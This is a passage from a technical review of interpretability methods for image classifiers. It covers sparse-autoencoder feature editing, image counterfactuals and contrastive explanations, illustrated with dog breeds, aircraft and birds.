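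SALVE's edit also weakens a group of neurons on every photograph, including those where the feature is inactive. This is because multiplying every class's weight on a neuron by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the neuron's activation by that factor. In the invented case above, an edit with α = 1 would lower the logit from 3 to 1 even if the feature's value were zero and other features accounted for the activity of both neurons. In that case, setting the feature to zero would leave the logit at 3.

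Flovik compared his method with two others, which also brought church accuracy close to zero with little damage elsewhere. The first adds a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the activations of every photograph. In the ResNet's penultimate layer, this changes each class's logit by a constant, which amounts to changing the classes' biases. The second, adapted from a method called ROME, rewrites the final weights so that one sample photograph of a church gets a very low church logit. It uses no SAE feature. Near-zero church accuracy therefore shows that some direction strongly favours churches over nine very different classes, which must be true of any accurate classifier for these ten classes.

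A second feature in *SALVE* is more informative because it is active on two classes. It responds to towers, both on churches and on petrol pumps shaped like columns. Suppressing it lowered accuracy for petrol pumps and left churches largely unaffected, while strengthening it raised accuracy for petrol pumps. Flovik's explanation is that the classifier has other evidence for churches, such as stained glass and steeples. The feature is thus shared in response but looks almost class-specific in effect. (Accuracy for chain saws moved slightly in the opposite direction, so towers may count as evidence against a chain saw.)

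Accuracy may exaggerate this specificity, because accuracy also depends on how close the decisions were before the edit. If the classifier recognised churches by a wider margin than petrol pumps, the church logit could have fallen as much as the petrol pump logit without changing the predictions for churches.

When Flovik repeated the analysis on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, more features were shared between classes. One feature was active on babies, boys and girls, while another responded mainly to aquarium fish. Suppressing the fish feature still lowered accuracy for its class, but strong edits disturbed other classes more than they had on Imagenette. Flovik attributes this to the simple SAE, which separated the features less well. The choice of classes probably matters too, because the baby feature would have looked specific to babies if the dataset had contained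 no other children. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so far more classes could share a malinois feature.

The outcome also depended on the batch size Flovik used to fine-tune the classifier. Moderate edits suppressed all ten Imagenette classes when each batch had 8 to 16 photographs, but fully suppressed only some of them when each batch had 64 to 128.

### Aircraft parts: blurring and suppression

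A dataset of similar classes is a better comparison for dog breeds. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) used photographs of 70 aircraft families. The classifier, a ConvNeXt-Tiny convolutional network, correctly classified 92.2 percent of test photographs. Its last feature layer divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with 768 activations per cell, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on these activations.

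Sharma picked eight features that seemed to correspond to parts of aircraft and took the 50 test patches that activated each one most. In one experiment, he blurred the most active cell and its neighbours in the photograph. In the other, he left the photograph unchanged and set the feature to zero in all 49 cells. He measured the second effect relative to an unedited SAE reconstruction to exclude reconstruction error. The table shows the average drop in the margin between the correct family and the highest-scoring incorrect one.

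| Main pattern | Most common family in the 50 patches | Margin drop, region blurred | Margin drop, feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing and engine area | Boeing 747, 100% | 4.62 | 0.352 |
| Biplane struts | DH-82, 98% | 3.37 | 0.186 |
| Landing gear strut | Dash 8, 100% | 5.40 | 0.160 |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 5.69 | 0.114 |
| Business jet windows | Gulfstream, 90% | 5.09 | 0.043 |
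| Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1, 78% | 4.80 | 0.033 |
| Airliner windows | Boeing 737, 78% | 4.01 | 0.016 |
| Flap track fairings | A330, 36% | 6.29 | 0.000 |

Blurring lowered the margin by 4.9 on average and changed 22 percent of the predictions. Blurring a random region of the same size lowered it by 1.1 and changed 4.5 percent. Setting the feature to zero lowered the margin by 0.11 and changed no predictions.

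These results are compatible because the two interventions remove different things. Blurring a block affects up to nine of the 49 cells and degrades every property visible there, along with every feature that depends on those properties. Setting one feature to zero leaves the other 8,191 unchanged. If forty features in a region each added 0.12 to the margin, blurring the region would lower the margin by 4.8 and suppressing one feature would lower it by 0.12, which is close to what Sharma measured. He similarly concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and places. He also notes that blurring can make a photograph unnatural, and that suppressing one feature can understate the importance of a property that several features encode.

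The absence of changed predictions means little on its own. An average loss of 4.9 changed only 22 percent of predictions, so most margins must have been far too wide for a loss of 0.1 to matter. The changes in margin are more informative. The four features whose strongest patches came almost entirely from one family lowered the margin by 0.11 to 0.35, while the other four lowered it by less than 0.05. The airliner-window feature contributed 0.074 to the correct family's logit but only 0.016 to the margin, presumably because it also supports other airliners. Eight hand-picked features can't establish a general rule, but we would expect this pattern if shared features raise the logits of several similar classes together.

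The aircraft results also help us interpret SALVE. Flovik could increase α until the classifier stopped predicting a class, whereas Sharma removed exactly what one feature contributed. If someone made a classifier miss every malinois by suppressing a black-fur feature, we would need to know whether they had set the feature to zero or pushed the activations much further.

### Bird markings

Stevens and colleagues edited features in individual patches of bird photographs. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the second-to-last layer of a CLIP vision transformer and fitted a classifier for 200 bird species to the model's output. A user selects part of a bird, such as a blue jay's wing, and sees which features are most active there, with example photographs for each. The user can then lower one of these features and compare the predictions. Four edits had these results:

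| Original prediction | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case, the newly predicted species resembles the original one but lacks the suppressed marking. This is better evidence that a feature is named correctly than a drop in accuracy, because the name helps predict which mistake the classifier will make. The Canada warbler is the closest parallel to the malinois, since its necklace is a black marking on an animal of another colour. If a feature encodes a malinois's black mask, suppressing it should move the prediction towards a fawn dog with a similar build and a paler face.

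However, Stevens and colleagues selected these examples. They found the features by manual exploration and don't report how often such edits succeed, whereas Sharma counted every result for his eight features. The examples also don't show whether the necklace feature matters for recognizing other species with black chest markings.

Stevens and colleagues also suppressed a sand feature in a model that labels each region of a photograph. The sandy regions became "earth, ground" and "water", and the other regions hardly changed. They take this as evidence that features work independently. The lack of change elsewhere is partly automatic, because setting a feature to zero changes nothing in patches where it was already zero.

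A whole-image feature can depend on several patch features. Gu and colleagues show that the patch features contributing most to one whole-image feature lie in different regions of a bird, and that editing them changes the reconstructed picture differently. A whole-image malinois feature could similarly combine patch features for a black mask, upright ears and a fawn coat.

### Features that follow families and features that follow appearance

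Chatzoudis and colleagues describe two features of a CLIP model that illustrate sharing between classes. One of them, feature 511, was active on 29 of 30 photographs of Western gulls, 27 of 30 of California gulls and 25 of 30 of herring gulls, but almost never on warblers or hummingbirds. The photographs that activate it most show birds that are grey above and white below. Chatzoudis and colleagues call the feature class-specific, but it was active on most gull species and on 23 of 30 mallards, so it can't identify any single species.

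They contrast feature 511 with feature 3067, which seems to respond to a white throat and a dark area around the eye. Feature 3067 was active on 18 of 30 ringed kingfishers, 7 of 30 scissor-tailed flycatchers and 4 of 30 Laysan albatrosses, which are not closely related. The contrast is less clear than they suggest, since four of the five species on which it was most often active are kingfishers. Still, a feature for black fur should behave more like 3067, and a feature for shepherd dogs more like 511. Both descriptions are based on when the features are active, not on how they affect any species' score.

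Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, measured how well features match families of classes. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. For each feature, they found the smallest branch containing all the classes that activate it, then calculated

coverage = classes that activate the feature / all ImageNet classes in that branch

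A feature active on every whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1 for whales. In one late layer of DINOv2, 90 features, a tiny fraction of the total, had a coverage of 1 for a group of several classes, such as whales, warships, or sharks and rays.

A clean black-fur feature would score badly on this measure. Black breeds are scattered across the dog family, so the smallest branch containing the groenendael, the Newfoundland and the flat-coated retriever also includes many breeds that are not black. If the feature were active on seven breeds and the branch contained all 120 or so, its coverage would be about 0.06. Low coverage can therefore mean either that a feature mixes unrelated concepts or that it follows appearance instead of ancestry.

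SAE training also doesn't select features for their usefulness in classification. Chatzoudis and colleagues strengthened all the features that were active on each CIFAR-100 photograph and raised a CLIP model's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. When they used the true labels of similar photographs to decide which features to strengthen, accuracy rose by 20.9 points. They conclude that many active features help to rebuild the activations without helping to identify the class. That is plausible, but the 20.9-point gain is weak evidence for it, because using the same labels without an SAE raised accuracy by 20.8 points.

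### Whether a second SAE finds the same feature

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs can produce different features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) trained SAEs on DINOv2, changing only the random seed, and measured how closely the feature directions agreed between runs. A common type of SAE scored about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. If a black-fur feature appears in one SAE but not in the next, it may be a product of the training run rather than part of the classifier.

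Features with similar directions can still have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features from separately trained SAEs by direction, then removed each feature and its match separately. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes in the network's output was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions.

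Li also gives a formula for how much two matched features differ in what they add to the edited layer:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions, ρ measures how well their activity agrees across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two features with the same direction and strength (c = 1 and r = 1) but only moderately similar activity (ρ = 0.6) have an error of 0.8, above the 0.25 that Li allows. This could happen if one SAE had a feature for dark muzzles on malinois and another had a feature for dark muzzles on pugs. Matching by direction alone would treat them as the same feature.

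Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 photographs, so larger training sets might give better agreement. A feature may also have no single match because the second SAE splits it into several. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) supports a related explanation, that features which don't recur individually can together span a subspace that does. For example, one SAE might have separate features for black masks and fawn coats, while another has one feature for the two together and one for the difference between them. Neither SAE's features would closely match the other's, but both pairs would span the same plane.

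In *SALVE*, ten SAEs trained with different seeds learned different sets of features, but suppressing the dominant church feature had almost the same effect in each. This fits the suspicion that the feature represents the whole class. The classifier's weights determine which direction raises the church score, so suppressing the church feature should have a similar effect in any SAE that has one. Features for finer details may be much less stable.

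Rare details are probably the hardest for an SAE to recover. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known directions so they could check what each SAE had found. A standard SAE's features had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true directions when there were 3,072 of them, but 0.37 when there were 12,288. Recovery also worsened when some directions occurred much more often than others, as some visual properties in ImageNet surely do.

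In these tests, SAEs that were more consistent across seeds were usually closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for the directions, so training a second SAE is a useful check on a supposed malinois feature. Choi and colleagues also propose a method that optimises the feature values separately for each input instead of computing them with one encoder. On vision and language models, its agreement between directions was 17.6 percent higher than the average for six kinds of SAE.

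### How dictionary size can create a class-specific feature

The researcher chooses the number of features in an SAE, called its dictionary size. In *Med-SegLens* (2026), SAEs for a network that outlines structures in medical images had broader features when the dictionary was small. Larger dictionaries split these into narrower features and left more features permanently inactive.

An SAE might split black fur by breed because doing so can lower its sparsity penalty. Suppose the classifier represents black fur and the general look of a malinois as two perpendicular directions of length one, both present at strength 1. An SAE with one feature for each has a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway between them needs a value of √2, or about 1.41, to produce the same activations. If the dictionary has room for this combined feature, using it lowers the penalty by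 29 percent without making the reconstruction less accurate. The combined feature would look like a feature for black fur on malinois, even though the classifier has no such unit.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that SAEs and similar methods can't avoid splitting hierarchies of concepts, so a split need not reflect how the network is organised. In its example, from language models, a feature for the text encoding base64 splits into separate features for the digits and letters within it. Shi and colleagues likewise warn that narrower features may improve the SAE's training objective without revealing anything more about the model. They also describe the opposite problem, called hedging, in which an SAE with too few features merges properties that often occur together. A small SAE might therefore merge black masks with upright ears, and a large one might split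 black masks by breed.

Splitting can also make a broad feature misleading. In what researchers call absorption, a general feature is inactive on some of the cases it should cover because a narrower feature represents them instead. A black-fur feature might be active on groenendaels and Newfoundlands but not on malinois, because the combined feature now represents their black fur. Someone who looked only at the SAE would then conclude that the classifier treats black fur on a malinois as separate from black fur on other dogs.

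Comparing SAEs of different sizes on the same classifier can show that a feature's apparent specificity comes from the SAE. For example, a small SAE may have a black-fur feature that is active on malinois as well as on black breeds, while a larger one has a separate feature for malinois, even though the classifier's activations are identical.

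## Changing the image and watching the prediction

Editing a feature inside the network shows how it affects the class scores, but not whether it responds to black fur. To test that, a researcher can edit the photograph by lightening the black mask of a malinois, leave the rest of the picture unchanged, and record both the feature's activation and the class scores.

An edit to the photograph also reaches further, because it changes every feature that depends on the mask. In the penultimate layer the total effect splits exactly into one share per feature:

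change in margin = Σⱼ [weight(malinois, j) − weight(rival, j)] × change in activation(j)

Suppose we lighten the mask, and the invented feature from the first section falls from 3.0 to 1.0 while the malinois's margin over the kelpie falls by 4.0. The feature's weight is 0.9 for the malinois and 0.3 for the kelpie, so it accounts for (0.9 − 0.3) × 2.0 = 1.2 of the drop in margin, and other features account for the remaining 2.8. If the margin fell but the feature stayed at 3.0, the classifier would be using the mask through other features, and "black fur" would be the wrong name for this one.

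### Recolouring fur and leaves

The closest published experiment compares cats with dogs rather than dog breeds. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

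| Training photographs | Tested on ordinary photographs | Tested on dark cats, light dogs | Tested on light cats, dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.4 | 93.9 | 45.8 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 70.9 | 48.5 | 92.8 |

A network that used only fur colour would misclassify almost every image once the colours were reversed. Accuracies of 46 and 48 percent therefore suggest that the two biased networks relied heavily, but not exclusively, on fur colour.

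Penzel and Denzler then took a photograph of a dog and darkened its fur step by step with an image editor that follows written instructions. This flipped the prediction of both biased networks. The ordinary network kept predicting "dog", though its score for "cat" rose. Darkening the background instead flipped no predictions. Editing the fur in ten photographs of cats gave the same pattern. A heat-map method marked the animal's fur, but its maps for the biased and ordinary networks were hard to tell apart.

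To summarise such a series in one number, Penzel and Denzler average the size of the slope over the n steps of the edit:

score = (1/n) Σₓ |slope of the output at step x|

For fur colour, the score was 0.0109 and 0.0110 in the biased networks and 0.0099 in the ordinary one. For the background, it was at most 0.0006. The score clearly separates fur from background, but it barely separates a network that decides by colour from one that doesn't, because it doesn't measure whether the output crosses the decision threshold. The significance test, which shuffles the steps 10,000 times, can detect systematic changes even when they are small, and it was positive for all six combinations of network and image change, including the tiny background effects.

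These networks learned to rely on colour because it almost perfectly predicted the label in their training photographs. A black mask predicts the malinois label much less reliably in ImageNet, because other breeds have one too.

Colour can also decide between classes that nobody has manipulated. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) recoloured three autumn maples green by hand, and a ResNet-50 then classified two as oaks and one as a willow, though three trees is a small sample. Where the colour is on an animal also matters. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) scores how strongly single edits to a bird influence a classifier, and colouring the head or the upperparts scored 0.55, about twice as much as colouring the throat or the wings.

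Experiments on whole photographs seem to give conflicting results about how much colour matters. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) compares the accuracy lost when photographs lose their colour, their texture or their local shapes. Colour mattered less than local shape for 94.2 percent of the thousand ImageNet classes, and less than texture for 77.6 percent. But in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, a classifier that had recognised 31 redbones and 35 Rhodesian ridgebacks recognised none of them after all three colour channels were rearranged. The results probably differ because the first experiment turned photographs grey, which removes evidence, while rearranging the channels gives a dog the wrong colour, which can be evidence for something else.

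We learn little about black fur from either manipulation, because both leave black unchanged. But redbones and ridgebacks are reddish dogs with little black on them, so the collapse in their predictions is a reason to suspect that a malinois's fawn coat matters at least as much as its black mask.

### Turning one unit up and drawing the result

The edits so far begin with a property that someone has already thought of. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, begin with a unit and let an image generator draw what changes. Their generator, StyleGAN-XL, can produce pictures of every ImageNet class from a list of numbers, w. They generated 5,000 pictures for each of several classes, using only pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and recorded the 2,048 penultimate activations r for each. Linear regression then gave a map from the activations back to the generator:

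w̃ = A r + b

A picture sent through the classifier, the map and the generator came out very similar, so a linear map seems to be good enough. To study unit j, Wehrheim and colleagues take the activations of a generated dog, vary r(j) across its normal range, and generate a new picture of a dog for each value. They run the classifier on each new picture, so the probability they report is a response to a visible change and not to the altered activation itself.

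They tested every unit on 100 pictures each of chihuahuas, pugs, Weimaraners, schnauzers and border collies. A unit counted as relevant to a breed if changing it altered the breed's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to only one breed, and a few to several. Changing the unit relevant to the most breeds altered properties such as the dog's colour or snout length, and sometimes the predicted breed. No single unit had much effect on the border collie.

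A unit that affects only one of five breeds could easily affect a dozen of the other 115 or so. The result for border collies is also ambiguous, because a probability near 100 percent can barely move even when the logits change a lot. If the classifier gives a border collie 99.9 percent, a unit that lowers the breed's logit by 3 relative to every other class still leaves it at 98 percent, so the unit fails the threshold. The same change takes a pug from 90 percent to 31 percent. The classifier may rely on many units to recognise border collies, or it may recognise them by a wide margin.

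To describe what each unit changes without looking at thousands of pictures, Wehrheim and colleagues trained a second network to outline nine parts of the dog, such as the ears and legs. They measured the area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle of each part. A sparsity score shows whether a unit changes one part or many:

s = (√k − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1)

Here x lists the changes in k measurements, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their sizes and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With nine parts, s is 1 if only one part changes, 0.79 if two change equally and 0 if all nine change equally. Most units had a low s, but a few changed almost only the legs or the ears. A unit for a black mask should darken the head, leave the body's brightness unchanged and hardly alter the area of any part.

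The method's main weakness is the map. Column j of A holds the generator settings that went with unit j in the training pictures. If dogs with black muzzles usually had upright ears in those pictures, turning up a black-muzzle unit may also raise the ears, since regression can separate the two only as far as they vary independently. The new picture then changes many units besides the intended one, and all of them contribute to the change in probability. To detect this, one can calculate the direct effect of a penultimate unit on each logit from its weights. If the new picture moves the logits much more than that, something else in the picture has changed too.

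The pictures are also all artificial, and the generator can't match the variety of real dogs. The method doesn't yet work for vision transformers. Wehrheim and colleagues add that training the map on more varied classes would shift it toward coarser differences, so a map for studying the malinois should probably cover only shepherds and similar dogs.

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) start from real photographs instead. They reconstruct a photograph with a diffusion model, then adjust the model's inputs until a chosen neuron's activation rises or falls, with a penalty for altering the main object. They tried this on neurons that Salient ImageNet's workers had voted spurious. In a photograph of a fiddler crab, raising one neuron's activation added sand and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically, although the crab hardly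 changed. Adjusting a neuron for the prairie chicken had the same effect with dry grass.

Augustin and colleagues compared their pictures with the feature attacks that Salient ImageNet's workers had seen. The attacks pushed the neurons' activations higher, but with artificial patterns. Although the features support the class, the attacks mostly lowered the classifier's confidence in it, presumably because the patterns also disturbed other features.

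The same procedure could help with feature 1770, which the malinois and the briard share. One would edit a photograph of a malinois to lower the feature's activation, penalising changes to the background rather than the dog, and see whether the dark fur fades or the eyes change. The optimiser may alter anything that affects the activation, so the result would suggest a property that could then be tested with a separate, narrower edit.

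### Shared parts as evidence

A classifier's decision rarely depends on one property, and a property that many classes share can still contribute. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) makes these contributions explicit with a scorecard. For one class at a time, it divides photographs into recurring parts and gives each part points.

The parts come from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, which stays unchanged throughout. Sixteen slightly shifted copies of a photograph yield a grid of 56 by 56 positions, each with its own list of activations. The method assigns each position to the most similar of twenty learned prototypes. Ten of these can count for or against the class, and the other ten absorb the rest of the picture. A small second network, the surrogate, sees only the map of which part lies where and learns to reproduce the classifier's yes or no. Training also rewards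 compact parts. Tredowicz and colleagues then replace the surrogate with a rule that a person could apply by hand:

accept if Σₖ points(k) × [area(k) > threshold(k)] ≥ required total

The square bracket equals 1 if part k covers more of the picture than its threshold and 0 otherwise. Across twenty randomly chosen classes, these cards agreed with the classifier 98.4 percent of the time, with equal weight on the photographs it accepts and those it rejects.

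The card for the school bus requires 5 points. Wheels and dark glass are worth 2 points each and appear in 78 and 63 percent of photographs of other road vehicles. Roof signs and yellow panels are worth 4 each and appear in only 9 and 11 percent. Wheels and dark glass together make only 4 points, but adding wheels to yellow panels raises the total from 4 to 6. Wheels can therefore bring a photograph up to the required score, though not by themselves. In one example, an ambulance scored only 2 points, for its wheels.

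How strongly a shared part supports a class depends on the alternatives. If wheels appeared on 90 percent of school buses (an invented figure), finding them would multiply the odds of a school bus against another road vehicle by only 90/78, or about 1.2. Yellow panels, if equally common on school buses, would multiply those odds by about 8. Against photographs in general, where the wheel group appears less than 1 percent of the time, wheels would multiply the odds by at least 90. Similarly, a black mask is probably strong evidence for a malinois over a teapot but weak evidence for a malinois over a German shepherd.

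Dog breeds have more parts in common than types of vehicle do. Each of the five parts on the beagle card appears in 22 to 32 percent of photographs of other breeds, so none is as specific as a school bus's yellow panels. The beagle card requires 6 points, and the table shows the card applied to two photographs.

| Part | Points | Area needed | Area on a beagle | Area on a black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
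| Top of the head | 5 | 0.64% | 5.23% | 0.03% |
| Paws and legs | 2 | 0.86% | 1.34% | 0.13% |
| Muzzle and face | 2 | 4.82% | 4.21% | 0.19% |
| Ears | 2 | 0.67% | 4.66% | 10.84% |
| Neck and back | 2 | 1.28% | 4.62% | 1.28% |
| Total | | | 11 points | 4 points |

Tredowicz and colleagues named the parts by looking at them. The part called "top of the head" is almost absent from the black dog, even though the dog has a head, so that part must depend on something about a beagle's head that this dog lacks. It could be colour, markings or shape.

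The high agreement also hides the card's weakness on similar breeds, because most of the rejected photographs in the test look nothing like the class. Among photographs from the five classes most similar to the beagle, the card rejected only 16 percent of those that the classifier rejected. Cards that also subtract points for evidence against the class raised this to 31 percent. A malinois card could likewise reach 98 percent agreement overall and still accept most German shepherds.

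### Deleting and pasting parts

So far the card only describes unedited photographs. To test whether the parts affect the classifier's prediction, Tredowicz and colleagues deleted and inserted them. In a deletion, they replaced the pixels of one part with those from the same place in another photograph. In an insertion, they pasted the part into a photograph of something else. As a control, they repeated each edit with the same shape moved to a different place. The table shows the average fall in the class's margin over its strongest rival after a deletion and the average rise after an insertion.

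| Edit | Class | Change from the part | Change from the same shape elsewhere | Parts that beat their control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Beagle | 0.99 | 0.42 | 66% |
| Deletion | School bus | 1.20 | 0.54 | 63% |
| Insertion | Beagle | 0.55 | 0.42 | 57% |
| Insertion | School bus | 1.58 | 0.99 | 63% |

The controls are essential because deleting a beagle's parts lowers the logit by 0.99, and deleting a region of the same shape elsewhere still lowers it by 0.42. If the parts mattered no more than their controls, deleting them would have the larger effect half the time. The observed 66 and 63 percent are clearly above chance but far from confirming every part.

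The comparison is also fairly lenient. A shape moved away from a beagle's ears will often land on grass, and almost any part of a beagle should matter more to the prediction than grass. A stricter control for a black mask would be to recolour an equally large patch elsewhere on the same dog.

Tredowicz and colleagues also ran the edited photographs through the surrogate. After a deletion from a photograph of the class, the surrogate's score and the classifier's margin moved in the same direction 72 percent of the time for beagles and 77 percent for school buses. But the surrogate's decision rarely changed when the classifier's did. Deleting one part changed the classifier's decision in 84 of 1,040 edits for beagles and 79 of 1,216 for school buses, and the surrogate's decision changed in only two and three of those edits (2.4 and 3.8 percent).

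The scorecards show how this can happen. The beagle in the table has 11 points and needs 6, so it would still pass after losing the 5 points for its head. The school bus in the same paper has 14 and needs 5. Under these rules, no single deletion could change either decision, but a single deletion sometimes does change the classifier's decision. Deleting all the supporting parts at once had a much larger effect. It changed the decision about 70 percentage points more often than deleting the same shape elsewhere.

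A summary can match a classifier's decisions almost perfectly and still be wrong about their causes, because it only has to match them on photographs where properties occur in their usual combinations. Suppose every malinois in a collection has both a black mask and a fawn coat, and no other dog has either. A rule based on the mask and a rule based on the coat would both agree with the classifier on every photograph. If someone lightened the mask in a photograph, the two rules would give different answers, and only one could correctly describe what the classifier uses. For this reason, Tredowicz and colleagues describe their cards as "not verified causal accounts".

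Imitating the classifier more closely does not solve the problem either. When Tredowicz and colleagues trained the surrogate on the classifier's confidence instead of its yes-or-no decision, the surrogate's decision changed in 12 percent of the cases where the classifier's did, and it predicted the direction of changes no better than before. The match was far better on chest X-rays, at 72 percent for fluid around the lungs and 59 percent for fluid in them. A plausible explanation is that the X-ray classifier gives each finding a single score, whereas an ImageNet decision also depends on the highest score among the other 999 classes, but the two experiments differ in other ways too.

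### Properties that work together

Editing one property at a time can miss the effect of a combination, just as removing one unit at a time can miss a pair of units with the same effect. If either a black mask or a fawn coat is enough for the classifier to predict "malinois", editing only one of them would leave the prediction unchanged, so both could look irrelevant.

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) measured how often software finds such combinations. They built 130 recognisers with a known dependence, such as one that gives a bird its full score only on a beach. An agent based on a language model generated and edited pictures to find the dependence. It then tested its conclusion on new pictures that should score high or low, and started again if the scores didn't match.

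Ten further recognisers depended on two properties each. The agent found both properties in four of the five recognisers that required both, and in one of the five that accepted either. An agent that never tested its conclusions found both in none of them. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent stops once it has found one sufficient property. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better. For the malinois, testing four versions of each photograph, combining a black or pale mask with a fawn or differently coloured coat, would avoid the problem of stopping at one property.

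### Edits that change too much or too little

These tests assume that the edited image shows the intended change, but often it doesn't. Image generators tend to draw a class as it usually looks. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) report that a strong generator drew an ordinary blue jay when asked for one with a yellow crown. A generator asked for a malinois with a pale face might draw the black mask anyway, and then an unchanged prediction wouldn't show whether the classifier relies on the mask.

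Bader and colleagues worked around this problem by generating two pictures together, one of the blue jay and one of a second bird that normally has a yellow crown, and averaging the generator's noise estimates wherever they were similar. Even so, they made 500 pictures for each combination of bird and property and kept the best 50. Of 1,485 combinations, 768 passed the checks by software and people.

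CLIP can compare any picture with any description, but it is unreliable for checking these edits. People picked out the new property 92.4 percent of the time, while two versions of CLIP managed 39 and 46 percent. Both versions chose the property that the edit had removed in about 27 percent of cases, perhaps because they recognised the species and inferred its usual colours. Networks trained to report a bird's properties before naming its species did no better. The best of them detected the new property in 45.7 percent of the edited pictures, although some exceeded 95 percent on ordinary photographs. A supposed black-mask feature could fail in the same way if it actually recognises the malinois. It would be right about nearly every ordinary photograph but stay active after the mask was edited out.

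An edit can also change too much. *LINE* tests a neuron's label by removing the named object from an image, so the editor has to invent whatever was behind it. Lightening the dog's black mask also requires invention, because black fur shows little shading and the editor has to make up the individual hairs of a pale muzzle. The new texture may affect the classifier as much as the new colour does. The eyes and nose also stand out more on a pale face. Restricting the edit to a region helps keep the rest of the picture unchanged. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes hair edits on 160 photographs of faces, in which a person painted rough strokes where hair should appear or vanish and a diffusion model filled in only those areas. A useful control would be to have the editor redraw the mask in black, so that any change in the prediction would come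 from the editing and not from the colour.

Subtracting the original picture from the edited one is a quick way to find unintended changes, but it can hide added black fur. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (2024) points out, for black feathers, that added black gives negative differences, which an ordinary image can't display. To see them, one has to subtract the edited picture from the original or plot the absolute difference.

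Some edits change the right answer. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions about pictures. It called a cat a domestic shorthair and cited its coat pattern. The test then gives the cat a pale body with a darker face, ears and tail, the markings by which most people recognise a Siamese. A new answer would show that the model uses the coat, but it wouldn't be a mistake. Lightening a malinois's mask is safer because the dog remains a malinois, even if it could no longer compete in a show. Blackening its whole coat produces a short-haired black shepherd that fits no variety of the breed, and a classifier could reasonably call it a groenendael.

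Real photographs avoid the editor's mistakes. To test how CLIP responds to orientation, Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals on a turntable, so that only the angle changed. A dog's mask is harder to vary. Photographs of the same malinois before and after its muzzle turned grey would come close, though the rest of the dog would have aged too.

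## Telling similar classes apart by contrast and absence

A black mask can be good evidence for a malinois without explaining why a classifier chose malinois over German shepherd. Both breeds are tan with a black mask, as Avelle points out in *Belgian Malinois vs. German Shepherd*, so a feature for black masks probably raises both scores. The choice has to depend on a difference between the breeds, which could be something a malinois lacks.

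### What decides between two classes

The invented weights in the first section made this point for a single feature. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, give the general rule for classifiers whose scores are weighted sums of the last activations. They subtract one class's weights from the other's:

u(j) = weight(malinois, j) − weight(German shepherd, j)

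Ignoring biases, the malinois logit minus the German shepherd logit is Σⱼ u(j) × activation(j). A change in the activations that preserves this sum moves both logits equally, so it can't affect which is higher. The choice between the two classes therefore depends on only one direction, u, in the 2,048-dimensional space of a ResNet-50's penultimate features.

Suppose a mask feature has a weight of 0.9 for the malinois and 0.8 for the German shepherd, and a second feature has weights of 0.1 and −0.6. Per unit of activation, the mask feature raises the malinois score far more, but the second feature adds seven times as much to the malinois's lead over the German shepherd (0.7 against 0.1).

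Jacovi and colleagues tested the idea on text. One of their networks classifies whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or is neutral. Such networks tend to answer "follows" when the second sentence reuses words from the first. The information about shared words mattered mainly for the choice between "follows" and "neutral". The test measured the probability of "follows" as a share of the combined probability of "follows" and one rival answer. Removing the information lowered this share by 0.433 when the rival was "neutral" and by only 0.006 when it was "contradiction".

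Heat maps that divide a class's logit among the regions of a photograph need the same correction. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that adding any one pattern to the maps of all classes leaves every probability unchanged. They therefore subtract the rival class's map from the map of the class being explained. If the malinois map and the German shepherd map are equally hot on the muzzle, the difference there is zero, and the muzzle had no effect on which breed scored higher.

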